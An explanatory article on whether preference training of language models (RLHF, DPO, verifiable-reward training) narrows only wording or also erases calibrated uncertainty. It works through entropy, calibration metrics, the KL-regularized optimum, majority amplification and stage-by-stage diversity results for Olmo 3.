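# Does preference training destroy a language model's calibrated uncertainty, or only its variety of style?

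## What is the difference between losing variety and losing calibrated uncertainty?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word or piece of a word in a very large body of writing, then train it further to work as an assistant. Much of this further training relies on preferences. People, or other models standing in for them, pick the better of two responses, and the training makes responses of that kind more likely. If the finished assistant is asked the same question twenty times, its replies will usually resemble each other far more than replies from the model before this further training.

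Preference training may narrow only a model's style, so that it gives the same range of answers in fewer phrasings. It may also remove information about uncertainty. Before preference training, a model often spreads its probability over several answers, and that spread can indicate how likely each one is to be right. If training removes the spread, users get one confident answer and lose that information. The two losses can look similar in sampled replies, so telling them apart takes care.

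### Probabilities, sampling and temperature

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives a score to every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the model assigns a probability to every possible response.

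Picking the token is a separate step. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so under fixed conditions the same question gets the same reply every time. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to its probability. Temperature, written T, adjusts the draw by dividing every score z by T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent with four possible next actions. The same four scores give the leading action a probability of 64% at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 45% at 2. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI tutoring systems, also stresses that temperature changes how the program explores the model's distribution without changing what the model has learned. A chatbot's monotony is therefore weak evidence about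 the model behind it, because the operator may just have turned the temperature down. At a temperature of 1, with no other filter on sampling, samples follow the model's own probabilities.

### The stages of training

Next-token prediction on a huge collection of text produces a base model. Everything after that makes it a tuned model, whatever the method.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. It keeps the next-token objective of the earlier training stage but changes the data to questions with good answers (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

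Preference training works on whole responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect judgments of which response is better, train a reward model to predict those judgments, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model, by training the language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses. Both methods roughly preserve the model's starting distribution over responses but make the better-scoring ones more likely.

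Verifiable-reward training (RLVR) is also reinforcement learning, but its reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests, rather than from preferences. A loss of variety during RLVR is therefore not direct evidence of what preference training does.

Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, which would suggest that the lost variety is harmless. Lambert also rejects the idea that tuning as a whole is superficial. Testing this requires models from before and after each training stage, but developers often release only the first and last. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. The developers trained their base model with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and published the model from the end of every stage, along with a variant trained with RLVR directly from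 the base model. Some of the 2026 recipes that Lambert surveys train ten or more specialist models and then merge their skills into a single student model, so a comparison of "base" with "tuned" can cover a lot of different training.

### One question, three diagnoses

Suppose someone asks a model why an adult has had a dry cough for two months. The model gives asthma a probability of 70%, acid reflux 20% and whooping cough 10%. It has two equally likely ways of wording each diagnosis, such as "It is asthma" and "The patient has asthma". That makes six possible responses, two with a probability of 35% each, two with 10% each and two with 5% each.

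An answer class is the set of all responses that give the same answer, however they word it. There are three classes here. Answer spread is how the model's probability is divided among the classes, and wording variety is how much the phrasing varies within a class.

Entropy puts both on one scale. For a set of probabilities p it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. It is zero when one outcome is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin, and it grows as the probability lies more evenly over more outcomes. The six responses have an entropy of 2.16 bits, which the chain rule for entropy splits exactly:

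H(response) = H(answer) + H(wording | answer)

2.16 = 1.16 + 1.00

The answer term is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 1.16 bits. The wording term is the average entropy of the phrasing within each class, weighted by the class's probability. Each diagnosis has two equally likely phrasings, which have an entropy of 1 bit, so the average is also 1 bit.

| What the model does | Total variety | Answer spread | Wording variety |
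|---|---|---|---|
| Three diagnoses, two wordings each | 2.16 bits | 1.16 bits | 1 bit |
| Three diagnoses, one wording each | 1.16 bits | 1.16 bits | 0 |
| Asthma every time, two wordings | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Asthma every time, one wording | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Total variety barely distinguishes a model that kept all its medical doubt (1.16 bits) from one that lost all of it (1 bit). A model that always answers asthma but has five equally likely phrasings scores 2.32 bits, more than the original, even though it has no doubt left. A diversity score computed on the raw text can therefore miss a loss of doubt that a patient would care about.

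Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, built a measure around this problem. They sample several answers, group the ones that mean the same, add up the probabilities within each group and take the entropy over the groups, which they call semantic entropy. In their illustration a model names the capital of France as "Paris" (50%), "It's Paris" (40%) or "London" (10%). The entropy is 0.94 over wordings but only 0.33 over meanings. (They use natural logarithms, so these figures are not in bits.)

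Separating answer spread from wording variety requires deciding which answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues use a classifier that checks whether each of two answers implies the other. It agreed with their own hand labels 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to reduce each response to a short canonical answer. "Reflux" and "asthma" are clearly different answers, but it is less clear whether "asthma" and "cough-variant asthma" should count as one. A coarser grouping counts some answer spread as wording variety, even though the model has not changed.

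### What calibration means and how to score it

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Calibration is a property of many answers, so nobody can check it on a single one. It is also separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong.

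Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The result depends partly on where one draws the bins. The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better.

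AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

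For example, a model might give twenty answers, ten with 90% confidence and ten with 60%. If eight of the first ten and four of the second ten are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 20 points, and the ECE is their average, 0.15. The table compares this with two other ways of assigning confidence to the same twenty answers.

| Confidence on the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
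|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 60% on everything | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Lowering the confidence to 80% and 40% repairs the calibration but doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidences. In the bottom row, the model reports 60% every time, a trick that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn about. Twelve of the twenty answers are right, so its ECE is perfect, though its Brier score is the worst of the three. Reporting the same confidence for every answer doesn't help the user choose which ones to trust, so a low ECE on its own is weak evidence that a model's expressed uncertainty is useful.

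### Spread can fall for a good reason

Suppose the base model in the cough example is given 100 similar cases and assigns the three diagnoses probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% each time. If each diagnosis is right about as often as its probability implies, the model is calibrated. Suppose that after tuning, the model puts 95% on its leading diagnosis and 3% and 2% on the others. The answer spread then falls from 1.16 bits to 0.33.

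The responses alone don't show whether anything has gone wrong. If the leading diagnosis is now right in 95 cases out of 100, the model's 95% confidence in it is as well calibrated as before, and the model is much more useful. If the diagnosis is still right in only 70, that confidence is 25 points too high.

The improvement is possible because the 70% reflected how much the base model got out of the description, not a fact about the patient. A tuned model that works through the same notes more thoroughly might use a detail, such as wheezing after exercise, that hadn't affected the base model's answer. Calibration can also get worse while answer spread increases. If a model flattens its probabilities to 40/30/30, its answer spread rises to 1.57 bits, but if its leading diagnosis is still right 70 times in 100, it is badly underconfident. So a fall in diversity isn't enough to show miscalibration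 without evidence of how often the answers are right.

Greater accuracy doesn't explain every loss of spread. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compares two small Qwen models before and after verifiable-reward training, using 256 responses to each question, grouped by final answer. The entropy over answers fell at every level of difficulty, even on questions that the base model almost never got right. On the harder questions, the trained models often concentrated on a wrong answer, which made an occasional right one less likely to turn up. The comparison didn't test preference training, but it shows that training can narrow a model's answers to hard questions without making them more accurate.

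### What the spread is supposed to match

So far the target has been the chance that each answer is true. For some questions that is the wrong target.

Whether the voting age should be 16 has no correct answer, or at least none that could be used to check if a model is right 70% of the time. A model's 70/30 split might instead represent the share of people who hold each view. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) argues for comparing a classifier's probabilities with the distribution of human judgments, using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If people divide 50/30/20 over three options and the model divides 70/20/10, the distance is 0.2, so a fifth of the model's probability would have to move to match the human distribution. Matching human judgments can conflict with being accurate. If 60% of a population believes something false,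 a model that matches the population gives the claim a probability of 60%, while a well-informed model calibrated to the facts gives it a probability near zero.

Some tasks call for variety even when no fact is uncertain. In rock-paper-scissors, the sound strategy is to play each move a third of the time, because an opponent can exploit any habit. Becoming more accurate about facts would not justify dropping two of the moves. Similarly, a request for a random number or a random city determines how probability should be spread across the possible answers. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models handle such requests poorly and collapse onto a narrow set of outputs.

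The same change can therefore be good when measured against one target and bad against another. Putting 95% probability on one option is fine for a diagnosis that is right 95% of the time, but it misrepresents a divided public and makes a rock-paper-scissors player easy to beat.

### Where to read the uncertainty

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's uncertainty. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D give the model's distribution over the answers in one step. But in free text, an answer's probability is split among all its wordings, and most users never see the token probabilities.

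Repeated sampling avoids this problem. One asks the model the same question many times, groups the replies by meaning, and counts the replies in each group. Nakkiran and colleagues take the largest group's share as the model's confidence, and so define calibration over meanings instead of tokens.

Stated confidence is a probability or degree of certainty that the model writes in its answer, such as "I am 80% sure". Users can read it directly, but it may not match the probabilities from which the model samples. In an example from *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), the prompt tells a model that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The model can repeat this figure correctly, but it does not sample "heads" with 70% probability. Training can narrow this gap. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models to sample from the distributions they state. On opinion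 distributions, among other tasks, this brought the samples closer to the target than the best prompting method did.

The remaining place to look for uncertainty is in the network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each token. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and estimates whether the answer is right. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on a forecasting model that had gone through a form of verifiable-reward training, and the probes were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence.

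These readings can differ for the same model. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) draws ten samples per question from tuned models and finds that on 40% of questions, all ten fall into one answer class. (A looser way of grouping the answers raises this to 79%.) On those questions, the samples can't help predict which answers are correct (AUROC 0.5), because every question gets the same score. The entropy of the token probabilities still reaches an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions, meaning that a correct answer has lower entropy than a wrong one about 60% of the time. This signal is weak, but it shows that ten matching answers do not prove the uncertainty has gone.

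## Why would preference training concentrate probability on one answer?

A preference-tuned model that gives the same answer ten times may be doing what its training favours. Next-token training and preference training score a model differently, and a model can do well on one score but badly on the other.

### Scoring a prediction and scoring a response

Next-token training uses log loss. At each step the loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a confident wrong prediction has a high loss. Suppose that in texts describing the patient with the two-month cough, the next word is asthma 70% of the time, reflux 20% and whooping cough 10%, and treat each diagnosis as one token. A model that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 1.16 bits. A model that gives 95%, 3% and 2% has a slightly lower loss when the next word is asthma and a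 much higher loss when it isn't, and averages 1.63 bits. A model that gives asthma 100% has an infinite loss as soon as the next word in one text is reflux.

No other set of probabilities gets a lower expected loss than 70/20/10 here, because log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probabilities get the best expected score. But these probabilities describe what people write, so if most writers repeat a myth, the loss is lowest when the model repeats it about as often as they do.

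Preference training scores whole responses. Suppose a correct diagnosis earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the three kinds of patient can't be told apart from the description. Answering asthma every time earns 0.70 on average. Sampling the diagnoses in proportion to their probabilities earns 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. Moving probability from a lower-scoring answer to a higher-scoring one always raises the average, so the policy with the highest average reward gives asthma a probability of 1.

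Preference training can concentrate probability on one answer even when raters only slightly prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two responses, where 51% of raters prefer the first. A reward model that captures this perfectly gives the first response a slightly higher reward, and a language model trained only to maximize reward then never gives the second.

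### Saying and believing

This supports an objection to much of the worry about lost calibration. A doctor who thinks asthma is 70% likely doesn't tell seven such patients that they have asthma and the next three that they have something else. The doctor says asthma every time, or better, "probably asthma". On this view a tuned model's sampling probabilities reflect a choice about what to say, and no longer show how likely each answer is to be right. If a tuned model puts 99% on answers that are right 70% of the time, the meaning of the number may have changed without any loss of knowledge. ("Belief" here just means whatever estimate of an answer's correctness one can recover from the model.)

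The objection is right about the sampling probabilities, but it doesn't show that the model's estimate stays accurate. To earn the most reward, a model only has to rank asthma first, and it would do so with an estimate of 40% or 70%, provided the other two diagnoses were lower. Rewarding the best single answer therefore creates no pressure to keep the estimate accurate or to destroy it. If the objection holds, researchers should still be able to find the estimate in the model's internal activations or its stated confidence.

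A single response can also express doubt. A model could answer "Probably asthma, though reflux is possible" every time without hiding its uncertainty, and preference training would favour that answer if raters did. But raters' choices aren't a proper scoring rule, so nothing ensures that they penalise a model by the right amount for writing 90% where 70% was justified. Reward models also tend to give confident wording higher scores, as a later section describes.

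The objection mostly fails for opinions and strategies, because there the model's outputs themselves have to vary. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player that always plays rock will lose to an opponent who plays paper, even if it has learned that the best strategy is to play all three moves equally often.

### The optimum with a penalty

Developers rarely maximize reward alone, since a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment and a language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of response y, π(y) for the model in training, r(y) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. Training then maximizes

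J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The solution has a simple form, which Lambert derives at length. Define a new distribution π* by multiplying each starting probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the results add up to one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting this for r(y) in J makes the π₀ terms cancel and leaves

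J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

For any two responses A and B, Z cancels, and the formula becomes a rule about odds:

new odds = starting odds × exp[(r_A − r_B)/β]

Suppose the starting model splits 60/40 between A and B, and A's reward is higher by 1.

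| β | Odds multiplied by | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 80.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.997% |

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the rewards.

The penalty doesn't restore calibration even when the reward is perfectly accurate. In the cough example, the three diagnoses have average rewards of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the starting model's probabilities match those rewards, the optimum at β = 0.1 puts 99.8% on asthma, although asthma is right in only 70% of cases.

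The starting model in RLHF has usually been through SFT already, and the formula doesn't cover the changes that SFT made.

### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

The reward gap comes from raters' choices. The standard reward model assumes the Bradley–Terry rule, under which the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the model is equally likely to give either answer before training and β = 0.1, the odds of A after training are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98% of the time.

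Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state this as a general result for two outcomes. If a share p of raters prefers a response, the optimal policy gives it a probability proportional to π₀ × p^(1/β). They report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises p to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows the resulting probability of the majority response when the starting model gives both responses equal probability.

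| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The same amplification could hurt problem-solving. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates work, a trained model may try constructions on every attempt and never solve it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, likewise warn that a slight majority among raters can become a strong preference in the model. (They define β the other way up, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty.)

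Amplifying the majority's preference isn't always a fault. Slocum and colleagues train on a preference dataset in which raters disagree 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may be random error. If 60% of raters pick the correct answer and the rest make mistakes, a model that gives the correct answer 98% of the time has in effect taken a majority vote, and it is more accurate than a typical rater. But on a question of values, the other 40% haven't made a mistake, and the same amplification nearly removes their view from the model's answers.

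Xiao and colleagues call the extreme version preference collapse, where the model virtually disregards minority preferences. They attribute more of the problem to the starting model. The trained model reproduces the raters' split only if β is 1 and the starting model is evenly divided. Suppose β is 1 and 60% of raters prefer A, but the starting model gives A only 10% of the time. Even with a perfect reward model, the trained model then gives A 14% of the time, so it still usually gives the minority's choice. Replacing the KL penalty with others from the same mathematical family doesn't remove the bias either.

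Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, to see how unevenly models assign probability before preference training. One response in each pair was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest that length may be responsible, since every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one. This possibility weakens the result as evidence about how models spread probability across different answers, because a short and a long response can have very different probabilities and still give the same answer.

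### Is the penalty itself to blame?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the collapse happens because the target distribution usually has only one peak, so perfect optimization with unlimited computing power would still produce a narrow model. With a reward gap of just 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they call commonly used, the higher-reward response becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as an alternative that was equally likely before training. They reject, for language models, the common explanation that the collapse comes from the direction of the KL divergence. KL isn't symmetric, and textbooks describe the "reverse" version used in RLHF as mode-seeking, meaning that a simple distribution fitted to one with several peaks settles on a single peak. But a flexible model can match a target with many peaks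 under either version of KL.

They also show how β determines whether the model favours a familiar answer or a rare one. In one simulation, a familiar response has a reward of 0.75, and a rarer one, about a seventh as likely at the start, has a reward of 1.0. The formula predicts that the two become equally likely at a β of about 0.13. The simulated model favoured the familiar response at 0.15 and the rarer one at 0.10. The optimum gives both a substantial share of the probability only when β is near the crossover.

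Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove a similar limit for verifiable-reward training in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. Once the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to β, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best one. A strong enough penalty keeps any model close to where it started, but at the usual strengths it is too weak to preserve much spread between answers that raters score differently.

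### What narrows depends on what raters reward

Two responses with equal rewards keep their starting odds whatever β is, because the exponential factor is 1. Preference training can therefore narrow some features of a response more than others. In the cough example, each diagnosis has two equally likely wordings. Training concentrates probability on one diagnosis and leaves the wordings at 50/50 if raters care only about the diagnosis, or concentrates it on one wording and leaves the diagnoses at 70/20/10 if they care only about the wording.

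However, people are rarely exactly indifferent. Slocum and colleagues predict that training will make a model pick one of two synonyms nearly all the time even when people have no strong preference, but by their formula the result depends on how slight the preference is. If the model starts from an even split, a 52/48 preference raises the favored word's probability to 69% at β = 0.1 and 99.97% at β = 0.01, while a 50/50 preference changes nothing.

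Rewarding a style can also concentrate probability on one answer. Suppose the starting model phrases asthma bluntly 80% of the time and the other two diagnoses bluntly 20% of the time, because they are less certain. Raters ignore the diagnosis but give blunt phrasing an extra 0.3 reward. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of a blunt response over a hedged one by about 20. Most of the blunt responses say asthma, so asthma rises from 70% to 89%. A style reward leaves the answer probabilities unchanged only if the favoured style is equally common across the answers.

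### Suppressed, but not erased

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so the starting model gives every possible response some chance. Multiplying by exp(r/β) keeps that chance above zero as long as the reward is finite. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and presents it as a guarantee against mode collapse, the concentration of a model on one of several good outputs. That overstates the result, because the remaining probability can be tiny. In the 80/20 example at β = 0.1, the minority response would appear about once in a million samples.

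Still, a one-in-a-million probability differs from zero because a change of odds can be reversed. In the two-answer case with an even start, sampling at a temperature of 10 would bring the 99.9999% back to 80%. That 80% is the raters' split, however, and recovering the starting model's own odds requires knowing the reward gap and dividing out its effect. Raising the temperature also fails for longer text, because temperature acts on each token separately and, as Slocum and colleagues found, quality falls quickly at temperatures above 1.

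### Where real training departs from the formula

DPO can go further than the optimum when its data contain no disagreement. The loss on one labelled pair is −ln σ(βm), where m is how far training has shifted the log-odds towards the preferred response over the rejected one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If 60 raters in 100 choose A, the average loss is lowest when βm equals ln 1.5, which is the optimum already described. If every label favours A, the loss keeps falling as m grows, so no finite shift is best, and the rejected response's probability falls towards zero whatever β is.

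Such pairs are common because datasets often record only the winner of each pair, without a vote count. Lambert reports that the preferred responses for Olmo 3 came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a version with 0.6 billion. In practice the shift stays finite because training stops after a limited number of steps and conflicting labels on similar questions partly offset each other. Some variants of DPO also assume that a fraction of the labels are wrong, which makes the best shift finite.

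The loss also controls only the gap between the two responses. Lambert describes cases in which both become less likely, but the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to responses outside the pair, which the preference data do little to constrain.

Reinforcement learning departs from the formula because it learns from samples. If a trainer draws eight responses per question, an answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 92% of the batches. In those batches it earns no reward, and the sampled answers can gain probability at its expense. If the trainer estimates the penalty from the same eight responses, the missing answer doesn't contribute to that estimate, so the penalty does little to restore its probability.

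GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Equal rewards should preserve the starting odds at the optimum. But across a range of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, in most cases 1, which the starting model already favoured. This training used verifiable rewards rather than preferences, and the result supports the paper's title less than it seems to. Unless the starting odds were already extreme, the formula doesn't predict a complete collapse here, so the path of training must have caused part of it.

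Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a mechanism. When training raises the average reward by gradient ascent, the push on each answer's score is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. Suppose a model outputs "1" 50% of the time, "2" 30% of the time and something invalid otherwise, and that valid answers earn a reward of 1 and invalid ones 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both valid answers have an advantage of 0.2, but "1" gets a push of 0.10 and "2" gets only 0.06. This widens the gap between their probabilities, which makes the next pushes more unequal.

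Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, based on a derivation that covers only reward without a penalty. All mixtures of 1s and 2s earn the same reward, so without a penalty the path of training determines which one the model ends up with. The drift also slows as invalid outputs disappear, because the advantage shrinks towards zero. A penalty pulls the model back towards the starting odds, but only weakly when β is small. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, some verifiable-reward runs leave the penalty out, and the formula doesn't apply to them.

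Training can also stop well short of the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on chat prompts with a learned reward model, a setup much closer to ordinary RLHF. They counted how many meaningfully different responses the model gave to each creative prompt. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 afterwards, depending on which of two standard algorithms they used. Both drops were well within the margin of error. A separate measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19, while the variety of word sequences increased.

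## Is what disappears wording or content, and at which stage of training?

When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a chat model, its outputs became slightly less varied in meaning but more varied in their word sequences. Whether tuning narrows a model can therefore depend on which of these one measures.

### Words, meanings and claims

All the common measures of output diversity use several responses to the same prompt. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measure diversity in wording, meaning and logical claims separately.

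A lexical score measures variety of wording by counting the different sequences of one to five tokens in a set of responses, adjusted for the length of the text. It treats "It is asthma" and "The patient has asthma" as different, although both give the same diagnosis. Because the score pools the whole set, a rich vocabulary within each response can raise it even if the responses paraphrase one another.

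To compare meaning, a separate model turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The score is the average cosine distance between pairs of embeddings, which is 0 for identical responses and about 1 for unrelated ones. The Vendi score uses the cosine similarities between the same embeddings to calculate an effective number of different responses. Two responses count as 1.75 if their similarity is 0.5, and as 1.22 if it is 0.9. But embeddings reflect topic and tone as well as the answer. Two long replies about a chronic cough can have similar embeddings even if one attributes the cough to asthma and the other to reflux, while a base model that goes off topic gets a high score.

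To measure variety in claims, Karouzos and colleagues use a classifier that estimates whether the responses imply or contradict each other. The score is 0 if they all imply one another, 1 if they are unrelated, and above 1 if contradiction outweighs agreement. Such classifiers learn from single sentences, so the researchers compare responses sentence by sentence, the first with the first, the second with the second, and so on. Two responses that make the same points in a different order can then look unrelated.

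*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) uses a base model to measure how diverse a set of responses is. The method feeds the responses to the model one after another and records how hard the last one is to predict, which is easier if the responses share a pattern. It then multiplies that difficulty by a coherence score so that gibberish doesn't count as diverse. On its best set of human-written responses labelled as high or low in diversity, the method sorted 84.6% correctly, against 89.7% for an embedding method. The base-model method can pick up any kind of similarity, so it doesn't distinguish a repeated diagnosis from a repeated layout.

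Measuring the spread of answers requires sorting responses into answer classes, which none of these scores does. A fall in embedding distance could mean fewer distinct answers, fewer ways of explaining them or fewer digressions.

### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 published versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarising news, solving maths problems, writing stories and discussing contested values.

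Two lines of models go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in that order. The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before answering, from SFT examples generated by two teacher models. The Instruct line answers directly, and its SFT examples come from a wider range of sources. Six more versions, called RL-Zero, go straight from the base model to RLVR. The researchers removed the Think models' reasoning before scoring, so the results cover only final answers.

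Averaged over the tasks, embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective responses out of 16 to about 1.8.

Karouzos and colleagues call the collapse semantic rather than lexical. On story prompts, the final Think model's lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. In both lines, lexical diversity rose on ten tasks but fell on five: one set of news summaries, two sets of maths problems and two sets of programming problems.

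On most tasks, tuning raised the lexical score and lowered the embedding distance, the opposite of what should happen if it removed only variety of style. But the higher lexical score doesn't show that tuned models have more ways of wording the same answer, because part of the gain may come from less repetition within each story. Base models often repeat themselves in long texts, which lowers a pooled word count.

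The results for logical claims are harder to interpret. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the final Think model's embedding distance was 78% lower than the base model's, but its score for claims fell only from 1.09 to 1.04. The Instruct model's fell to 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the Think model still takes different positions or is just incoherent. Unrelated sentences also score about 1, so the high score is weak evidence that the model still expresses different opinions.

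### The stage with the largest loss depends on the recipe

The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The Instruct line's 38% loss is a net figure. Its SFT started from the Think line's SFT model, which had already lost 62%, and recovered about 24 points, so SFT can widen a model's outputs as well as narrow them. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think line lost so much because its examples came from only two related teachers. That is plausible, but the two lines also differ in their starting model and response format, and the researchers didn't test the number of teachers separately.

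The averages combine very different results across tasks. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 63% of the base model's diversity on a task about predicting what code does, and 48% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. On the PRISM value questions, SFT had already removed 65%, and DPO removed only 11%. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, DPO increased diversity by 21 points and RLVR then reduced it by 37 points.

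Much of the diversity behind RL-Zero's 93% may have survived because the training changed these models so little. On GSM8K their first answers were right 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. RL-Zero's diversity is therefore not strong evidence for skipping SFT and DPO.

Diversity declined more steadily in an older model, OLMo 2 7B. Khoriaty and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt from each training stage and found that diversity fell at SFT, again at DPO and again at RLVR.

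### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer kinds of right answer?

A model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers, and that loss of variety is desirable. To separate this effect from narrowing among correct responses, Karouzos and colleagues computed embedding distance over all 16 responses and then over the correct ones alone. If the two distances fall by a similar amount, most of the loss is narrowing among correct responses, but if the distance among correct responses barely changes, most of it is discarded errors.

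The distances below run from the base model to the final Instruct model, and the last column gives the shares that Karouzos and colleagues report.

| Task | All responses | Correct responses | Share due to narrowing among correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 83% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 57–64% across three maths sets |
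| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 38% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | under 10% |

The MBPP share is less certain than the others, because the Instruct model's distances imply a share of about 62%. The models are also compared on partly different questions, since a question counts for a model only if that model answers it correctly at least twice. The base model's figures therefore lean towards easier questions.

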